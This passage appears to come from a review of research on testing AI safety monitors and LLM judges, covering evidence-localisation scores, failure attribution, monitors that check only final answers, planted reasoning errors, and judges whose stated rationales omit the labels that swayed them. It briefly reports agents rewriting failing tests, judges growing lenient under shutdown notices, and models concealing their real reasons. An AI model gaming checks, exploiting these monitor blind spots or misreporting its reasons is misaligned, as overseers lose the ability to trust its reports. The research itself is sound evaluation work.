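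2 × (words in common) ÷ (words in the explanation + words in the passages).

The four guards averaged between 9.5% and 14.9% on evidence, but these scores may understate how well they locate the harm. The score counts the words an explanation shares with the right passage, so an explanation that accurately describes the passage in different words gets little credit. A long explanation loses credit even if it quotes the passage in full. The verdict scores are therefore much easier to interpret than the evidence scores, and a fairer test would require the guards to return only a quotation.

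### Naming the failing step without reading the run

High evidence scores can also mislead. Failure attribution methods try to identify which step caused an AI agent to fail at a long task, and researchers score them by how often they name the step in the answer key. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried a rule that always names the last step without reading anything.

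One test used customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes airline bookings or retail orders. On three sets of failed runs, the last-step rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. A method based on the agent's internal activations scored 31%, 53% and 12% on the same sets. GPT-4o, which read the runs, also did worse than the rule.

The rule succeeds because, when an agent gives up, the answer key marks the point where it did so, which is nearly always at the end of the run. τ-bench judges a run by the final state of a database, so Naagarajan and Streif could replay a failed run, stop at each point, and check whether the correct actions would still complete the task. A step is decisive if the task was still possible before it and impossible afterwards. In a larger collection of 596 failures, only 66 had such a step. In most of the others, the agent had given up, either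 by stopping or by handing the customer to a person.

In 38 failures where replay confirmed the decisive step, the best of three rules (always pick the first, middle or last step) was right 44.2% of the time. Random guessing would be right 42.5% of the time, which is high because many of the runs are short. The estimate is rough with so few runs, but picking by position had essentially lost its advantage over guessing.

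A method that scores below the last-step rule may still have analyzed the run carefully. GPT-4o tended to name an early mistake that led to the failure, which is a sensible choice, but the answer key marks the point where the agent gave up. When the researchers explained this to another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another, but it still trailed the rule on both.

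Position matters less in other benchmarks. Who&When contains failed runs by teams of agents, some built automatically and some designed by people. Always naming the first step is right in 15.9% of the automatic runs, compared with 25.4% for the best original result. On the hand-designed runs, the best original result was 8.6%, which is worse than the 12.1% from always naming the last step. Several later systems clearly beat these rules.

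Current models do better still. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were 43% to 52% accurate on the automatic runs and 25% to 39% accurate on the hand-designed ones. These percentages are consistent with samples of 63 and 28 runs, so the lowest score on the hand-designed runs would be only seven correct answers, compared with about four for the best fixed-position rule.

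The labels used to score these tests are often debatable. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous. In TRAIL, another collection of failed runs, 81% of the 143 runs contain more than one marked error, so many of the failures have more than one sufficient cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several failing steps per run and has GPT-5.1 grade the reasons a model gives for each. This is fairer to the model being tested but relies on another model's judgment. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent redo a step and measures how much the outcomes change, which tests what the failure depended on without labels.

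### The baselines an evidence test needs

Suppose that in a test set for the forum, the violation is in the last sentence of 70% of the posts. A monitor that quotes the right sentence 75% of the time has gained only five points over a rule that always quotes the last one. Naagarajan and Streif call this difference the positional lift:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule that ignores the content.

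They choose the best rule on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half, so that the rule isn't scored on the runs used to choose it. They repeat this over many random splits, then test whether the lift could be due to chance, correcting for the number of methods compared.

A method's lift over simple rules depends on which rules the tester thinks of. In the automatic runs of Who&When, always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first. That is also slightly better than the best original result. A positive lift therefore shows only that a method beat the rules it was compared with.

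For images, the equivalent baseline is a box in the same place on every page. Lee and Choi report a no-skill baseline for average precision but none for location. A language model selected where the added text would go and may have selected some parts of the page more often than others, so a fixed box could score well. Finding the best fixed box on half of the pages and scoring it on the rest would show whether it does.

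Tests also need a baseline score for a monitor that quotes the whole message. If a message has 200 words and the marked passage has 20, that monitor would score 2 × 20 ÷ (200 + 20), or 18%, on the word-overlap measure in *TRACE*. This is higher than any of the guards' averages, although the real figure would depend on the lengths of the texts and passages. Similarly, Lee and Choi's scoring uses the best match when a model returns several boxes, so a monitor could raise its score by drawing more of them. Testers should limit the number of boxes or penalise extra ones.

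The hardest shortcut to rule out is reading the page while ignoring the instruction. Every screenshot in Mind2Web-Injection contains one piece of added text. A monitor that flagged every page and drew a perfect box around that text would have 100% recall, 100% localisation accuracy, and the maximum Evidence-Aligned Detection score of 1.0. It would also flag every harmless page, and its image-side counterfactual score would be zero. Evidence-Aligned Detection counts only attacks, so it means little without the false positive rate and the results on the twins.

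The counterfactual scores need to be read alongside recall, as did the scores from the test with deleted rules. A monitor that flagged one obvious attack and passed its counterfactual version would score 100%, even if it missed every other attack.

### A benchmark that scores only detection

Some researchers decide not to score evidence. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and 1,505 acceptable responses to the same requests. The misbehaviour includes writing insecure code, giving in to a user's wrong suggestion, and exploiting loopholes in a task. The benchmark reports only the share of misbehaviour that a monitor misses and the share of acceptable responses that it flags.

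Yang and colleagues use yes-or-no labels because trustworthy labels are scarce even for whether a response contains misbehaviour, and a yes-or-no label leaves less room for ambiguity. They add that this choice doesn't mean monitoring in practice is a yes-or-no matter. Their reasoning is strongest for misbehaviour that has no single location. When a user's suggestion sways a model, the influence can run through the whole response, and an annotator who had to mark one sentence would choose arbitrarily. The problems with failure attribution support their caution, because a forced choice in that task produced an answer key that a rule could match without using the content.

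They did try asking monitors to quote evidence, although they didn't score the quotations. For four of the monitors, they report the results with and without this request:

| Monitor | Missed, verdict only | Missed, with quotations | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
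| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

All four monitors missed less, but three raised more false alarms, and their balanced accuracy fell by about 4 to 7 points. False alarms rose even though the longer prompt told monitors to be conservative and to report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. The prompt also asked for categories and severity ratings, so the quotations may not be the only cause. Either way, if a developer tests a monitor with quotations and then runs it without them, its error rates will differ from those in the test.

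AutoMonitor-Bench has no evidence labels, but it could still help test why monitors flag responses. Each request comes with one bad response and one acceptable one, so testers could count the pairs in which a monitor flags only the bad one. A monitor that reacts only to the topic of the request would flag both or neither. However, the two responses can also differ in length and style, so a monitor could still tell them apart by an irrelevant difference. In the 962 examples about bias and giving in to suggestions, the researchers inserted the misleading cue themselves and kept a bad response only if the same model had answered correctly without the cue. They therefore know what caused each wrong answer and could ask monitors to name it.

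## Monitors that check the answer instead of the reasoning

Some monitors read the reasoning that an AI model writes before it answers or acts, and flag any step that looks wrong. Such a monitor can take a shortcut by checking only the final answer. If the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong too, so the monitor can correctly flag the reasoning without following it. The hard case is a correct answer with a false step, because a monitor that checks only the answer will miss the error.

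This case also most closely resembles deliberate misbehaviour. A coding agent that can't fix a bug might rewrite the failing test so that it passes. The result looks fine, and the problem is visible only in the steps the agent took.

### Eight monitors and 237 physics solutions

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors check reasoning or mainly check answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The 237 solutions contained no planted errors.

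For each solution, the researchers recorded whether the final answer was correct and the first step, if any, that contained a false statement. Unproved but plausible claims didn't count as errors, and neither did trying an approach and dropping it. False statements counted even if the model later corrected them.

| Final answer | Reasoning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No false step | 130 |
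| Wrong | False step | 83 |
| Correct | **False step** | **24** |

Eight monitors, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, judged whether each solution contained an error and named the first false step. Their knowledge of the reference answer varied across four conditions. In the first, the blind condition, a monitor saw only the problem and the solution. In the second, it also saw the reference answer, described as unverified. In the third, it was told that the reference answer was known to be correct, but that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In the fourth, it saw its blind verdict again, learned the correct answer, and could revise the verdict.

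| What the monitor knew | Balanced accuracy | Exact localisation |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Answer known to be correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Correct answer, after a blind verdict | 0.783 | 0.418 |

Exact localisation is the share of the 107 faulty solutions that a monitor both flagged and traced to the right step. Even with the answer, the monitors did this for fewer than two in five faulty solutions. A developer who looked only at balanced accuracy would miss this and conclude that the answer had made the monitors much better at checking reasoning.

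The type of solution explains most of the difference. Knowing the correct answer raised recall by 29.9 percentage points, to about 95%, on solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step, recall fell by 8.3 points, from about 52% to 44%. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from −19.6 to +3.0 points, so there is no evidence that the answer helped on these solutions and no firm evidence that it hurt.

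Monitors also flagged fewer sound solutions once they knew the answer, which contributed to the higher balanced accuracy. One would expect this if they took a matching answer as a sign of good reasoning. When the researchers left out all solutions with wrong answers, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.586 to 0.597.

The answer even made a weak monitor look strong. Qwen3-32B was close to guessing without the answer, with a balanced accuracy of 0.528, while Fable 5 reached 0.844. With the answer, Qwen3-32B caught 96% of the solutions with wrong answers and Fable 5 caught 99%.

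### A rule that reads only the answer

Suppose a program flags a solution if its answer differs from the reference answer, and otherwise lets it through. On this dataset, it would flag all 83 solutions with wrong answers, none of the 130 sound ones, and none of the 24 with a correct answer and a false step. Then

recall = 83 ÷ 107 = 77.6%

balanced accuracy = (77.6% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 88.8%.

As Yeadon and colleagues point out, this rule scores 0.888 without finding any of the 24 hard cases or naming any step. The monitors averaged 0.796 with the same information, and none reached 0.888 when scored blind.

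The rule scores so well because most of the faulty solutions also have wrong answers. If the dataset had contained 83 faulty solutions with wrong answers and 83 with right answers, the rule's recall would have been 50% and its balanced accuracy 0.75. Anyone who gives a monitor the reference answer should also report this rule's score as a baseline, just as a test of failure attribution needs the score for always naming the last step.

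### Swapping the reference answer

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from other faulty solutions in ways that make their errors easier or harder to spot. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution the same and changed only the answer they presented as correct. They ran this test on seven of the eight monitors.

The researchers first took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told the monitors that each wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions the monitors flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer.

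Monitors let through some errors that they had already found. In 177 cases, a monitor identified the exact first false step without being given an answer. It passed 2 of those solutions when given the true answer and 98 when given the false one.

The second swap used 50 sound solutions. For each, the researchers took a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question and presented it as correct. The share of sound solutions flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. Of the 199 new flags, 165 (82.9%) were for a step in the reasoning instead of the conclusion.

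That last percentage is less surprising than it seems. The monitors had to name a step when they flagged a solution, and a step picked at random from a ten-step solution would come before the last one 90% of the time. It is still a problem for anyone reading the output, who would see a specific complaint about the physics in step 4 with no sign that the mismatched answer had prompted it.

Stronger monitors weren't safer. The two best monitors in the blind condition were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which flagged 84% of the faulty solutions, and Fable 5, which flagged 83%. When the researchers endorsed the wrong answer, those rates fell to 27% and 19%.

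### Is it reasonable to trust the answer?

A monitor that treats the reference answer as correct has good reason to use it when checking a solution. Yeadon and colleagues accept this, and their data show how much difference it should make. Of the 107 solutions with a false step, 24 had a correct answer, compared with all 130 sound solutions. A correct answer should therefore multiply the odds that a solution contains a false step by 24/107, or about 0.22.

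If a monitor puts the probability of an error at 70% after reading the steps, that probability should fall to about 34% once the monitor is told the answer is correct. A probability of 95% should fall only to about 81%. These figures assume that the answer doesn't affect how convincing the error looks. It would therefore be sensible for a monitor to drop its doubtful flags and keep its confident ones, and some of the 98 abandoned findings may have been doubtful.

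The defence justifies the monitor's method but not the test. Researchers who want to know whether a monitor can follow an argument learn little from a score that also reflects its ability to compare two answers. In deployment, the monitor may also have no trusted answer to compare against, in which case its test score will overstate how well it works.

Even a trusted reference answer can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and judged the reference answers to 16 of them incorrect or physically defective. They corrected the answers they used, but a less careful tester might not. A model that gave the same wrong answer as the benchmark would then benefit from the first swap by accident.

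The 24/107 figure also comes from honest mistakes, which usually lead to wrong answers, whereas a model that cheats is trying to produce an acceptable result. If every cheating run produced an acceptable result, the multiplier would be 1, and such a result would be no evidence of good conduct. Checking the answer instead of the reasoning could therefore work well on physics mistakes but fail badly on sabotage, though the study contains no sabotage and can't measure this.

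### People disagree about which step is wrong

Exact localisation assumes that each faulty solution has one first false step that experts can identify. In a pilot, six annotators independently reviewed 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on which step was the first false one only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% when counting choices one step apart as agreement.

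The main study had the same difficulty. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all of them by debating each other's proposals. On the solutions that both groups labelled, the physicists and the models agreed 79.3% of the time about whether there was an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing who had proposed each label.

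A monitor's choice of step may therefore be defensible even when it differs from the label. On the 19 solutions where the physicists' and models' choices all matched the final label, average exact localisation was 38% without the answer and 63% with it, well above the figures for the whole set. But these errors may also have been unusually clear, so we can't tell from the higher scores how accurate the monitors would be with perfect labels.

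The labels are weakest for the 24 hard cases, 16 of which depend on the lead author's decision. The reviewers also knew the reference answers, so they could have overlooked errors in solutions with correct final answers, as the monitors did.

Most of the 24 errors were also unimportant to the conclusion. Eight were in an exploratory detour or were later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in algebra or arithmetic that left the requested result unchanged. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of these addressed whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge would raise or lower a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "lower", but its reason was that the amplitude would fall, which is the wrong quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

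A monitor that passes a solution with a repaired slip has missed an error under the study's rules, but a physics teacher might pass the solution too. When the monitors didn't see the correct answer, they caught the two serious errors in 14 of 16 verdicts, a higher rate than for the other errors. When they saw it, they caught the serious errors in 9 of 16. Two solutions are far too few to support a conclusion, but a safety team would care most about serious errors like these. The swap experiment avoids the question of which slips count as errors because it depends mainly on whether the final answers were right, and the physicists and the models agreed on that for 95.6% of the solutions.

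### Planting errors in correct solutions

Researchers can avoid arguments over labels by planting the errors themselves. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo did this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) to test CoT-Pass@k, a published measure of mathematical reasoning. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of a model's k attempts reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@k also requires an LLM judge to approve the reasoning in that attempt, so that lucky guesses don't count.

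They took 720 correct solutions and made edited copies of each. One copy had a single number changed in the middle of the reasoning, and another had only the final answer changed. In a third, the same wrong answer replaced the right one everywhere it appeared, so the reasoning seemed to support it. The table gives the share of each version that each of three judges accepted. The measure's designers used R1-distill as their judge.

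| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing the number in the middle made no measurable difference to any judge. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions whose final answer didn't match the reasoning, but they were more lenient when the wrong answer appeared throughout the solution. A judge that checked the mathematics should not be more lenient there, since that version contains more errors. R1-distill accepted most of the wrong answers in both versions, so checking that the answer matches the reasoning explains its behaviour less well.

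A lenient reader might treat one changed number as a typo, especially if the later steps use the correct value. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand how much each changed number affected later steps. This weakens the result for the middle edit, but doesn't explain why two judges preferred the solutions with more errors.

When k was 64, requiring the judge's approval lowered the score by an average of 19.7 points for older models but only 4.1 points for newer ones. The smaller drop could mean that newer models rarely reach a right answer by bad reasoning, but a judge that overlooks planted errors can't establish that. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes such a measure publish how its judge responds to planted errors. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) uses planted errors to test a judge of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, because no labels exist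 for the reasoning errors that models really make.

### Withholding the answer may not be enough

A monitor that can solve a problem itself can check the answer without being given it. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked nine leading models to grade solutions to school and competition maths problems, most of which the models could easily solve. The faulty solutions had valid answers, but the researchers had shuffled the steps, removed a necessary step, removed a premise from the question, or replaced the argument with a circular one.

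OpenAI's o1 marked down only 25.2% of the solutions with flawed reasoning but correct answers. Newer models did better. GPT-5 marked down 51.6% and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, marked down 83.4%, though it still passed about one in six. When the answer was also wrong, every model caught at least 97.4% of the solutions.

The researchers also recruited 195 people, who caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with correct answers and 80.3% of those with wrong answers. That gap of about 6 points is much smaller than the gap for most of the models. But people were only given problems from the easier of the two main sources, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

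To test whether the answer was responsible, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. This reversed between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts, depending on the model. The models were right to reject the altered solutions, which now had wrong answers, but they had accepted the same flawed reasoning when the answer was correct.

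On easy problems, a blind test doesn't stop a monitor from checking only the answer. Testers need either problems the monitor can't solve or enough solutions with correct answers but false steps to score as a separate group.

### Students who get the right answer by mistake

*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives the example of a student working out (−8) − (−5). The student takes 5 from 8 to get 3, then puts a minus sign in front because the question contains negative numbers. The result, −3, is right, but the same rule would give the wrong answer to (−5) − (−8).

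One study examined 20,964 explanations from a maths platform, labelled by expert raters. About 38% of them had a wrong answer and a misconception, while only 343 had a correct answer and flawed reasoning. A program that simply flagged every wrong answer would catch about 96% of the misconceptions. Training on such data puts little pressure on a model to learn more than whether the answer is wrong.

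T5, a small language model that the researchers trained on these explanations, seems to have learned roughly that. It caught at least 98% of misconceptions that came with a wrong answer but only 57% of those that came with a correct one. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, caught 84% of the misconceptions that came with a correct answer. The test had only 61 such cases, so Gemini's true rate could plausibly be between 72% and 91%.

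The models that caught more of these cases also raised more false alarms. At the rate these cases occur on the platform, Gemini would raise about 4.3 false alarms for each one it caught. Two Llama models caught about as many as Gemini but wrongly flagged roughly a third to nearly half of the sound explanations. A developer who reported only recall on the hard cases would leave out these errors.

Two types of question accounted for 71% of the correct answers with flawed reasoning. In both, a common mistake happens to give the right result for the numbers in the question. A teacher can fix this by changing the numbers so that the mistake gives a wrong answer. Someone testing a monitor should instead look for questions like these, because they produce the hard cases that ordinary test sets lack.

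The pattern appears in AI-written work as well as students' work. Gemini caught 83% of reasoning errors in AI-written competition maths solutions with correct answers, compared with 93.5% in those with wrong answers. The gap is smaller than in the physics study, where the monitors had the reference answer.

### Flawed explanations and incomplete ones

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had each of ten models produce the hard case, a correct answer to a question with a deliberately wrong explanation. The same model then read its own output, without being told where it came from, and judged whether the answer was correct and the reasoning wrong.

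The models said yes 79% of the time on average, with GPT-4o at 100% and GPT-5 at 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's higher score doesn't make it the better monitor, because the expected answer was always yes and a model that agreed with everything would score 100%. GPT-5 may also have sometimes failed to write a wrong explanation and then judged it fairly. The test measures whether a model agrees with itself. To measure accuracy, it would also need to include sound explanations and ask the same question about them.

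The models did worse when the explanation was incomplete rather than wrong, agreeing that something was missing only 46% of the time. Sun and colleagues found the same weakness when they removed a necessary step from solutions, and people did little better than chance on these.

The prompt can greatly affect what a judge flags. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), judges noticed 31% of omitted steps with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error, while wrongly flagging 20% of sound reasoning in both cases. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%.

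People also disagree about whether an omission is an error. The rules in the physics study allowed solutions to skip a derivation as long as no step stated anything false, but Sun and colleagues told their graders to mark down solutions that did this. A monitor could therefore give the same verdict on the same solution and pass one test but fail the other because the rules differ, not because its ability to follow an argument does.

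### How accurately monitors find the faulty step

Some monitors score much higher at locating errors than those in the physics study. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that reads each reasoning step as another model writes it. Its prompt lists nine kinds of error, such as miscalculating, ignoring a condition in the question, or repeating the same thought in a loop. The best version, which used Gemini 3 Flash, correctly identified the first faulty step in 87.1% of 450 faulty chains of reasoning, compared with 68.0% for a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps.

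The monitor raised a false alarm on only two of 193 sound chains (1.04%), so it didn't achieve this by flagging everything. Without the list of errors, the same model found the right step only 63.1% of the time.

Accuracy was much lower for one kind of error, where the reasoning ignored a condition in the question. The best version found the right step in only 42% of these cases. Such reasoning may contain no false sentence, so the monitor has to detect that the condition is missing.

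The physics monitors located only 26% of errors without the reference answer, and the difficulty of the material is a likely reason. The physics solutions contain leading models' natural mistakes on problems that many experts would find hard. Many of the chains that Wang and colleagues used concern grade-school maths, and some contain errors that attackers had induced, including obvious loops. Reading one step at a time doesn't explain the difference, because exact localisation fell to about 20% when Yeadon and colleagues hid the later steps from the physics monitors.

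Wang and colleagues don't report a separate score for chains that reach a correct answer despite a faulty step. The 87.1% therefore shows that a monitor can locate many errors precisely, but not whether it still does so when the final answer is correct.

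## Whether judges' stated rationales reveal what decided the verdict

Monitors also write rationales for their verdicts. The shortcut monitor's rationale, for example, is convincing but leaves out the tenant's anger, which decided the verdict. To measure how often this happens, researchers add an irrelevant label, check that it changes verdicts, and count how many rationales mention it.

### Swapping a label and reading the reasons

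In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested LLM judges that choose the better of two responses and give a short reason. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair, they added invented labels, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and a sentence dating the other response to 1950. Then they swapped the labels, kept everything else the same, and ran the judge again.

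On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label, and in 42 when it had the 1950 label. The verdict shift rate is the difference:

verdict shift = 0.72 − 0.42 = 0.30, or 30 points.

The acknowledgment rate is

rationales that mention the label ÷ all rationales.

For GPT-4o, the acknowledgment rate was zero. Its rationales credited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

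The shift is a net figure, because a verdict that moves towards the older answer cancels one that moves towards the newer. A shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed, but as many as 86 could have. The acknowledgment rate includes rationales for pairs in which the label made no difference, so even a judge that always disclosed the label's influence wouldn't score 100%. If exactly 30 verdicts depended on the dates, such a judge would need to mention the dates in only 30% of its rationales, but GPT-4o never mentioned them.

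### Judges that mention the label and still follow it

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label, again with 100 pairs per dataset and condition. These are the results for date labels with five of the judges:

| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Acknowledged | Shift, stories | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
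| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | **57%** | 29 points | 5% |

Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in more than half of its rationales for factual answers, but the dates shifted its verdicts about as much as GPT-4o's, so mentioning them didn't remove the bias. A developer could still have read a few of these rationales and seen that dates were a problem. On stories, the rationales almost never mentioned the dates, although the shift was nearly as large. The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had a shift of 71 points on stories and never mentioned the dates.

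A judge's rationale can also cite a label that has little effect on the verdict. When the labels gave the authors' ethnicity, it came up in 46% of Qwen3-235B's rationales for factual answers and 25% of Gemma 3's, but swapping the labels shifted their verdicts by no more than 3 points. With 100 pairs, a shift that small could easily be chance. A developer who relied on these rationales would look for an ethnic preference that the test didn't find.

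Some of these labels may be relevant. An explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably out of date, and an expert's answer is more likely to be right than a stranger's. GPT-4o's shift of 18 points towards answers labelled as an expert's, over those from an unknown source, could be a sensible use of the evidence. But that wouldn't justify leaving the preference out of the stated rationale, and the argument is weaker for short stories.

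These judges are old models by the standards of late 2026, and they were choosing the better response, not deciding whether anything was harmful.

### Silent influences on safety verdicts and loan decisions

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, ran a similar test on safety verdicts. Three open-weight judges labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The researchers then added a notice that, depending on the version, said low scores would lead to retraining or shutdown, or high scores would lead to release to millions of users. These consequences have no bearing on whether a response is harmful.

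The largest change on the safety datasets came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful responses without a notice and 23.3% with the notice about wider release. Most changes were much smaller. Across 72 combinations of judge, dataset, type of response and notice, the share flagged fell in 46, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The judges sometimes flagged fewer harmless responses too, so the notices seem to have made them more lenient in general rather than worse at telling harmful responses from harmless ones.

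DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for words about the notices, found none, and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. The search may not have worked as intended. Its terms include "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and some of these words should turn up by chance in thousands of passages about harmful content. The paper also reports 4,560 judgments by this model, while its results tables cover only 3,460. The changes in verdicts don't depend on the search, but someone would need to read a sample of the reasoning to confirm that it never mentions the notices.

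*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition of silence in testing seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. For each factor that might sway a decision, a language model wrote two versions of an application, one emphasising the factor and one removing it. Only where the decision differed between the two versions did the researchers check whether the reasoning cited the factor as a reason. Repeating it as a fact about the applicant didn't count. They called a factor an unverbalised bias if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision differed.

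One such factor was religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases in which its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its reasoning described the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

This design avoids both weaknesses of the acknowledgment rate, since it leaves out unaffected decisions and ignores passing mentions. However, a model's decision can also change at random between runs, and in those cases there is no hidden factor to cite. The effects are also small, mostly between 3 and 5 points in the hiring task. Many of the factors that one model used without mentioning were not unverbalised biases in another, and in 83% of those cases the reason was that the other model cited the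 factor openly.

### Explanations that change with the label

A label can affect a rationale even when the verdict stays the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call a judge cue-invariant if changing the labels C while keeping the texts X fixed affects neither its ranking r nor any measurable property φ of its explanation e:

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X].

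Five small open-weight judges compared pairs of summaries that one language model had written to have the same content in different words, so neither summary deserved to win. The judges saw no labels, true source labels, false source labels, or an impressive but meaningless badge.

Tapwal and colleagues report that even when the verdict didn't change, the judges' explanations changed by an average of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. These figures are hard to believe, because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 under the paper's formula, so the explanations would have to be nearly opposite in meaning. The numbers may be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines as a measure. New wording doesn't prove rationalisation either, since almost any edit to a prompt can change how a model phrases its answer. The evidence that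 explanations moved towards the label is weaker. For Mistral-7B, the most affected judge, about 43% of the explanations were closer to a description of the favoured label than to one of the other label.

In the clearest result, judges ranked the summaries under false labels and were then given the true ones. 76% to 85% of each judge's verdicts changed, although the summaries were the same. Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding hardly helped, as 76% to 82% still changed. The share fell to between 5% and 22% when judges had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries using only those notes.

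More frequent ties don't explain that improvement. Without labels, judges that wrote notes declared a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons. Judges that only considered the four criteria also tied often, in 71% to 84% of comparisons, but still changed most of their verdicts later. Having judges record the evidence before the verdict seems to matter more than asking for more reasoning. However, the judges could still see the labels while writing their notes, so the notes could favour one summary. The study reports no confidence intervals and covers only summaries, so a developer would need to repeat it before relying on this procedure for safety verdicts.

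### Altering the reasoning itself

A cue in the prompt can sway a verdict without passing through the written reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasoning has any influence by inserting text directly into it. The study gave three open-weight models 50 requests, such as to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without inserted text, each model's lists almost always included the expected item, which was Einstein for the scientists request.

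The researchers then edited the model's reasoning to include a reason for leaving out that item, as if the model had written it. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were extreme, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that still included the item | Answers that disclosed the reason |
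|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The inserted reasoning clearly changed the lists, but the models usually attributed the omission to something else, such as a wish to cover a range of fields.

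The disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues describe asking the question after all 30,000 altered runs, but in some of them the model had still included the item, so it had nothing to disclose. Leaving out those runs could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons from 35% to as much as 63%, but its rate for extreme reasons would rise only to about 7%. The scoring was also strict, counting an answer as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

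All three models disclosed plausible reasons much more often than extreme ones. If monitors behave the same way, their explanations will be least informative when the real reason is worst. None of the models was acting as a monitor, though, and making a list is much simpler than applying a policy.

A developer is better off keeping the reasoning that a monitor writes before its verdict than asking it to explain the verdict afterwards. Anyone who read the altered reasoning would have found the inserted sentence immediately, but someone who asked the model for an explanation usually wouldn't have learned about it.

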